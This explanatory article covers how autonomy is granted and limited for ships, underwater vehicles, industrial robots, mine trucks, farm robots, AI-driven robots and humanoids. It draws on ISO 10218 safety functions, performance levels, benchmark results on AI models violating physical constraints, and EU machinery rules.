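In 2024, the Norwegian classification society DNV introduced AROS, a family of notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. Navigation, engineering, operations and safety have separate notations. Each specifies the mode, from remote control through decision support and supervised autonomy to full autonomy, and whether the people in control are on board, on land or both. A ship could therefore have supervised autonomy for navigation while engineers on land control its machinery remotely.

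A buyer or an insurer learns much more from this than from the word "autonomous". The flag State, and sometimes the coastal State, must still give the ship permission to sail in that mode. Even a ship with DNV's notation for full autonomy would need someone ready to take over if its flag State applied paragraph 8.7.2.

### Autonomy without a link

A human may be unable to take over an underwater vehicle, because radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater. Some vehicles have a cable, but a free-swimming one has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is three kilometres from its support ship, a message and its reply take at least four seconds. At 5,000 bits per second, a plausible rate for such a link, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 27 minutes to send. An operator can send a short command such as "come back",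 but can't steer the vehicle around a rock using live video.

Beyond the range of the link, the vehicle has only the permissions it received before the dive. Satellite positioning doesn't work underwater, so the vehicle estimates its position from its speed and direction. With an error of 0.1% of the distance travelled, it could be 100 metres off course after 100 kilometres. The mission plan therefore has to leave a margin around every boundary. It must also specify the depth limits, the energy reserve and the decisions the vehicle may make alone, such as detouring around an obstacle or taking a closer look at something on the seabed.

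The right fallback depends on where the vehicle is:

| Problem | In open water | Under an ice shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery | Surface and call the ship | Turn back while there is still enough energy to get out |
| Uncertain position | Surface for a satellite fix | Retrace the route or follow a sound beacon |
| Serious leak | Drop a weight and float up | No good option, because floating up traps the vehicle |

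Suppose a vehicle has a range of 200 kilometres and keeps 20% of its energy in reserve. That leaves 160 kilometres for the round trip, so it must turn round no more than 80 kilometres under the ice, or sooner if it will face a current on the way back. The operators have to include this rule in the plan, because they can't order the vehicle back once it is out of contact.

In February 2005 the British research vehicle Autosub2 was lost under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. An inquiry couldn't establish the cause for certain, but a power failure and an accidental abort were the leading explanations. An abort makes such a vehicle float up, so crews can usually recover it in open water.

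Before Autosub3 went under Antarctic ice, researchers and outside experts reviewed its fault history and assessed how likely each fault would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in different settings, including open water and under an ice shelf. This was more useful than counting failures, because a fault that delays a mission by an hour in open water can lead to the vehicle's loss under ice. In 2009 Autosub3 completed six missions under the Pine Island Glacier, covering about 500 kilometres.

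Those dives were fully autonomous in the sense that nobody could take over. The vehicles' owners could accept this partly because a failure under the ice was very unlikely to hurt anyone, though it would mean losing an expensive vehicle and its data. The same vehicle needs stricter limits near a harbour, where it could surface under a boat or hit a diver. Its operators may be able to communicate with it there, but they should still plan for the link to fail.

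## How is autonomy granted to industrial robots?

A welding robot in a car factory usually works without supervision from its first day of production, because a fence keeps people out of its reach and the robot stops when someone opens the gate. Factories therefore rarely grant a robot autonomy in stages. They restrict who can select each operating mode, and they require the robot's safety functions, such as the stop at the gate, to be very reliable.

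The main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the *application*, which includes the robot's tool, its program and the object it works on. In Part 2, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety around people depends on the whole application. For example, a light arm that may be harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous when it holds a knife. LEA-1 ties each grant of autonomy to a task and a site for a similar reason.

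The integrator, the company that builds the robot cell, assesses the risks of each task before the robot starts work. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recommends that workers take part and that everyone on the team sign the assessment. Even identical robots need separate assessments, since one might stand beside a wall, where it could crush someone, and another beside a walkway. The integrator then tests the cell on site, and the employer verifies the results. Later, the employer can compare a checksum, a short code that changes when the safety settings do, to check whether anyone has changed them.

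Granting autonomy to a fenced robot doesn't require much evidence that it is good at its job, because the fence protects people even if it does the job badly. The danger rises when someone goes inside the fence. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing or maintenance, rather than during normal production.

### Three operating modes

| Mode | Purpose | Where people may be | What lets the robot move |
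|---|---|---|---|
| Manual at reduced speed | Programming and adjustment | Inside the fence | A person holding an enabling device, at no more than 250 mm/s |
| Manual at high speed | Checking a program at closer to working speed | Inside the fence, with extra precautions | The same device, after a deliberate choice of a higher speed |
| Automatic | Production | Outside the fence, unless the application is designed for sharing | The program |

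The mode selector locks in each position, for example with a key, and each position allows only one mode, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. An access code can replace the key, and the employer decides who has access. A sensible employer would let machine operators select automatic mode, limit manual mode to trained programmers and maintenance staff, and let even fewer people use manual high speed.

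An *enabling device* is usually a three-position switch on the handheld control unit. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if she lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. Holding the switch serves as an acknowledgment that she has to keep renewing. The 250 mm/s speed limit gives her time to use the switch. At that speed, the arm moves 12.5 cm in half a second, compared with 1 m at 2 m/s.

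Manual high speed leaves much less time to react, so it needs other limits. Universal Robots' *Operational Mode* tells users to restrict the space in which the arm can move, and the speed limit returns to its default after five minutes of inactivity. After the robot changes from automatic to manual mode, the programmer also has to fully release the enabling device and press it again, so a device already held in the middle position doesn't count as a new acknowledgment.

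Before the robot starts in automatic mode, the operator has to:

- leave the cell and make sure that nobody else is inside
- close the gate and restore any safeguards she suspended for programming
- reset the safety system
- give a separate start command

The robot must also accept start commands from only one place at a time. In a draft of Part 1, ISO (2020) called this single point of control. The rule matters because the command may come from another machine. OPC Foundation's *10.4 OperationalModeEnumeration*, a reference for factory software, lists a separate mode called "automatic external", in which another controller, such as the one that runs the production line, controls the robot. A programmer inside the cell has to be sure that this controller can't start the robot while she is holding the enabling device.

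### Resetting the robot after a stop

A *protective stop* happens when a safeguard detects a possible danger, such as someone opening the gate or interrupting a light beam. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because the person who closed it may be inside. Someone has to press a reset button before the robot can restart.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, treats the reset as a safety function of its own. The operator must perform it deliberately, using a separate control outside the danger zone, from where they can see that nobody is in the zone. The reset works only if the safeguards are functioning. It permits a restart, but starting any motion takes a second command.

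This is a better acknowledgment than most takeover requests allow. The operator only has to check whether anyone is in the cell, which she can usually do by looking, and she has as long as she needs because the robot is standing still. Even if she presses the button out of habit, the robot doesn't move until someone starts it.

OSHA describes an accident that shows what can happen without this step. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. The sensor had worked correctly, but a clear beam did not show that the cell was empty.

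The reliability of a reset depends on how much of the cell the operator can see from the button. If a machine hides part of the cell, the designer can put a second button in the hidden corner. The operator presses that one, walks out and presses the outer button within, say, 20 seconds. This proves she went to the corner, but a colleague could still slip in behind her. A badly placed light beam that stops the robot 30 times a shift encourages operators to reset it by reflex.

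The robot may restart without a reset if sensors monitor the whole space while anyone is in it. OSHA describes a *monitored standstill*, in which the motors stay powered but any movement by the robot triggers an immediate stop. When the last person leaves, the robot can resume by itself. A beam across the entrance can't support automatic restart because it detects people only as they pass.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

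ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function by its *performance level*, which sets a range for how often the function may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when someone needed it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
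| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one every 114 years of continuous operation. At that rate, a factory that ran 500 such robots day and night could still expect about four dangerous failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to rely on the safety function before anyone finds the fault.

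By the 3/n formula, one robot's gate switch would have to run for 342 years without a failure to show that it meets the upper limit for level d. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, the number of backup channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. They can do this because relays and switches are simple, and manufacturers have tested large numbers of them.

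The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d for nearly all safety functions. The 2025 edition gives each function its own default, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee:

| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c |
| Protective stop | d |
| Enabling function | d |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | d |

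The emergency stop may have the lowest default because it is a backup that depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button. A designer can choose a different level, but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. The new edition also defines a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, for which level b is usually enough.

A performance level describes a safety function, not the whole robot. Suppose an AI model controls an arm that packs kitchen tools beside a worker. Level d for the speed limit means that the limit will rarely fail. It doesn't measure how often the model will pass the worker a knife blade first. When that happens, every component is working as designed, so an engineer would have had no component failure rate to include. Eide and Holt similarly point out that robot standards in general cover collision forces and emergency stops,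 but not whether a robot recognises that it should refuse an instruction.

Safety functions and runtime assurance can limit the effects of a bad decision only if someone has first defined the danger in terms of something measurable, such as speed, force or position. This makes it easy to enforce a speed limit of 250 mm/s near a person, but hard to enforce a rule against handing anyone something that could hurt them.

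### Speed and separation monitoring

Some applications have no fence. With *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot must stop before she can reach it. ISO first published the distance formula for these applications in a 2016 specification, and the 2025 edition covers the calculation in a mandatory annex. In simplified form:

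S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person
- T_r is the time the system needs to react, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking
- C allows for a part of the body that the sensor doesn't detect, such as an outstretched arm
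- Z allows for errors in measuring both positions

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s², C is 0.85 metres and Z is 0.1 metres. At 1 metre per second, the robot takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, so

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.85 + 0.1 = 2.05 metres.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop after reacting | Minimum distance to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 3.39 m |
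| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 2.05 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 1.53 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.31 m |

As a person walks towards the robot from four metres away, it slows down step by step. If its lowest working speed is 0.25 metres per second, it stops when the person is 1.31 metres away. It speeds up again as the person leaves. The robot's permission to move can change several times a second without anyone selecting a mode or pressing a reset. This is acceptable because the permission depends on a distance that the system measures continuously.

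The formula's result is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If a worker runs at 3 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second, she covers 0.7 metres more than the formula allows before the robot stops, which uses up most of the 0.85 metres reserved for her arm. The robot's speed also needs its own safety function, as OSHA points out, because a robot moving faster than the speed used in the calculation needs more room to stop.

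Another method, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but keeps it too gentle to injure anyone. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that pushes a hand away from contact that traps it. The standard limits both force and pressure, and a sharp workpiece can exceed the pressure limit even when the force is small. Some applications combine the two methods. The robot works fast when nobody is near, and when someone approaches, it slows to a speed at which contact is harmless.

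### Driverless trucks in mines and warehouses

ISO 10218 covers robot arms better than vehicles. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes the hazards created when a robot moves around a site on a mobile platform or driverless truck. Those machines have their own standards, though many sites still separate them from people, as a fence does.

Some large mines run driverless haul trucks that weigh around 400 tonnes when loaded. The trucks work in an autonomous zone that has controlled entrances instead of a gate switch. To drive in, a person typically needs training, permission from the control room, and a vehicle that broadcasts its position and displays the trucks' planned routes. Before anyone gets out to walk, the trucks have to be stopped or kept out of that area. When a truck needs maintenance, it leaves the production area or stops at a designated place, and an authorised worker switches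 it to manual before driving it away.

These controls depend on an accurate map and on drivers who use their displays. In August 2014, at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, a driverless truck turned at an intersection into the path of a water truck. The two collided, and the water truck's driver suffered minor injuries. The state's mines regulator found that the driver had not known where the driverless truck was going and was not making full use of the display. It also criticised how the mine managed changes to the roads in its control system.

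The driver had permission to be in the zone, but this gave no protection during the turn. A mine therefore has to treat a new intersection as a change to the ODD and test it before driverless trucks and ordinary vehicles share it. Weather can also change the ODD. According to press reports, two driverless trucks collided at the same mine in March 2019 after heavy rain made the roads slippery. Controlling entry to the zone does not make wet roads safer, so someone also needs the authority to suspend the trucks when it rains.

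Warehouses use both fenced and open areas. Amazon's early robots carried shelves around areas that workers normally did not enter. In 2019 the company described a vest that lets technicians enter these areas by signaling nearby robots to slow down or change their routes. A technician who forgets the vest loses this protection, as does a mine worker whose vehicle has no transmitter. In 2022 Amazon introduced Proteus, a robot that moves among workers and detects them with its own sensors. Workers near Proteus don't need a vest, but the robot must detect people reliably enough to replace the fence.

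### A farm robot whose user chooses the level

A field is harder to fence than a warehouse, and the person in charge is often a farmer with no robotics training. *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform* (Moraru, Zhivkov et al., 2023) proposes three levels of autonomy for a robot that cuts blackgrass, a common weed in cereal crops. A drone photographs the field, software estimates where the weed is growing, and the robot follows a plan to remove it.

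| Level | Who makes the plan |
|---|---|
| Low trust | The farmer, action by action |
| Partial trust | The robot proposes a plan, and the farmer questions it until she accepts or rejects it |
| Full trust | The robot, without human approval |

The farmer starts at the lowest level and stays there until she knows the robot and has used it on a representative number of her fields. At the middle level she can ask why the robot chose one action over another. The aim is for her to learn when the robot's plans are likely to be wrong, which is a better goal than simply making her more confident.

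Moraru and colleagues did not specify how many fields the robot must complete or how many mistakes it may make before promotion, and they had not yet evaluated the levels. The farmer decides when to promote the robot based on her own trust, so a persuasive robot could reach full trust before that trust was warranted. This is tolerable for decisions about weeds, because she mainly risks her own crop. But the robot weighs up to 250 kilograms and carries blades, so it could also injure walkers on footpaths, who have not agreed to that risk. Its ability to detect people and stop therefore needs separate evidence and should be the same at all three levels.

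### Robots run by large AI models

Developers increasingly use large AI models to interpret instructions and plan a robot's movements. ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests how well such models understand physical danger. Its three parts test whether the models can recognise risks of injury in text and images, notice danger developing in a video, and obey the limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use or how far it can reach.

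Eide and Holt report that every major model in the benchmark, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated such constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. The models did better with dangers described in text than with dangers shown in video, and small models that can run on the robot did worse than large ones in data centres. This matters for safety because a robot may need to react faster than a distant data centre can respond.

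The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations and tests a model's responses without the safety functions of a complete robot, so the rate doesn't mean that 30% of a robot's actions are dangerous. Developers have since replaced all three models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind added a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, to its evaluation of Gemini Robotics 2.

Still, a robot that faced ten such situations an hour and broke a constraint in 30% of them would do so three times an hour, which is three million times the highest failure rate allowed at performance level d. Even a model a thousand times better would be far too unreliable to serve as the safety function. An engineer can let the model choose which box to lift, but a separate system has to limit the arm's speed and force.

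### Humanoids

For most industrial robots, the last resort is to cut the power, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. A 65-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 570 joules when it falls, while an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms moving at 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a balancing robot may have to move to a lower-risk position instead of stopping at once.

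This weakens the usual argument for safety functions. If a fenced arm's controller fails, the brakes close and the arm is safe, but a standing humanoid is safe only while its controller keeps working. The humanoid might be able to kneel before switching off, but the kneeling software then becomes part of the safety function and needs the same standard of evidence.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Eide and Holt list it as a committee draft in September 2026, a stage at which experts are still negotiating the requirements. Companies have started using humanoids anyway, and Agility Robotics reports that its Digit robot works commercially in logistics facilities. Until there is an agreed way to test a fall, the cautious choice is to put the fence back and keep people further away than the robot's height plus its reach.

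### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 under its Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its robot meets the Directive's requirements on the subjects they cover. The Machinery Regulation will replace the Directive only about four and a half months later, on 20 January 2027.

The Regulation adds several requirements that affect autonomy:

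- An independent body has to assess a safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
- A machine with such behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Autonomous mobile machines generally need a supervisory function, through which a person receives information and alerts from a distance. If this function is off, the machine must not be able to operate.
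- Whoever makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protection, takes on the manufacturer's duties. This includes changes to software.

Like a performance level, the first requirement applies only to safety functions. A learned system that detects people and triggers the stop may need an independent assessment, but the rule doesn't cover one that only chooses what to pick up while a conventional scanner triggers the stop. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep AI out of their safety functions, which is probably the safest design for now. But bad decisions that no scanner can detect, such as the knife held blade first, get less outside scrutiny.

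The wording could also be disputed for a model that was trained before the sale and has not changed since, because a manufacturer might argue that the model's behaviour is no longer evolving. An independent assessment would still be sensible for a system that detects people, because freezing a model does not correct its mistakes.

The supervisory function resembles the IMO's requirement that someone be ready to take over a ship. Someone must be able to reach the mobile robot, but nobody has to watch a screen continuously. The supervisor may restart the machine remotely only if she can see the area where it moves, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. Almost the same conditions apply to the reset button beside a robot cell.
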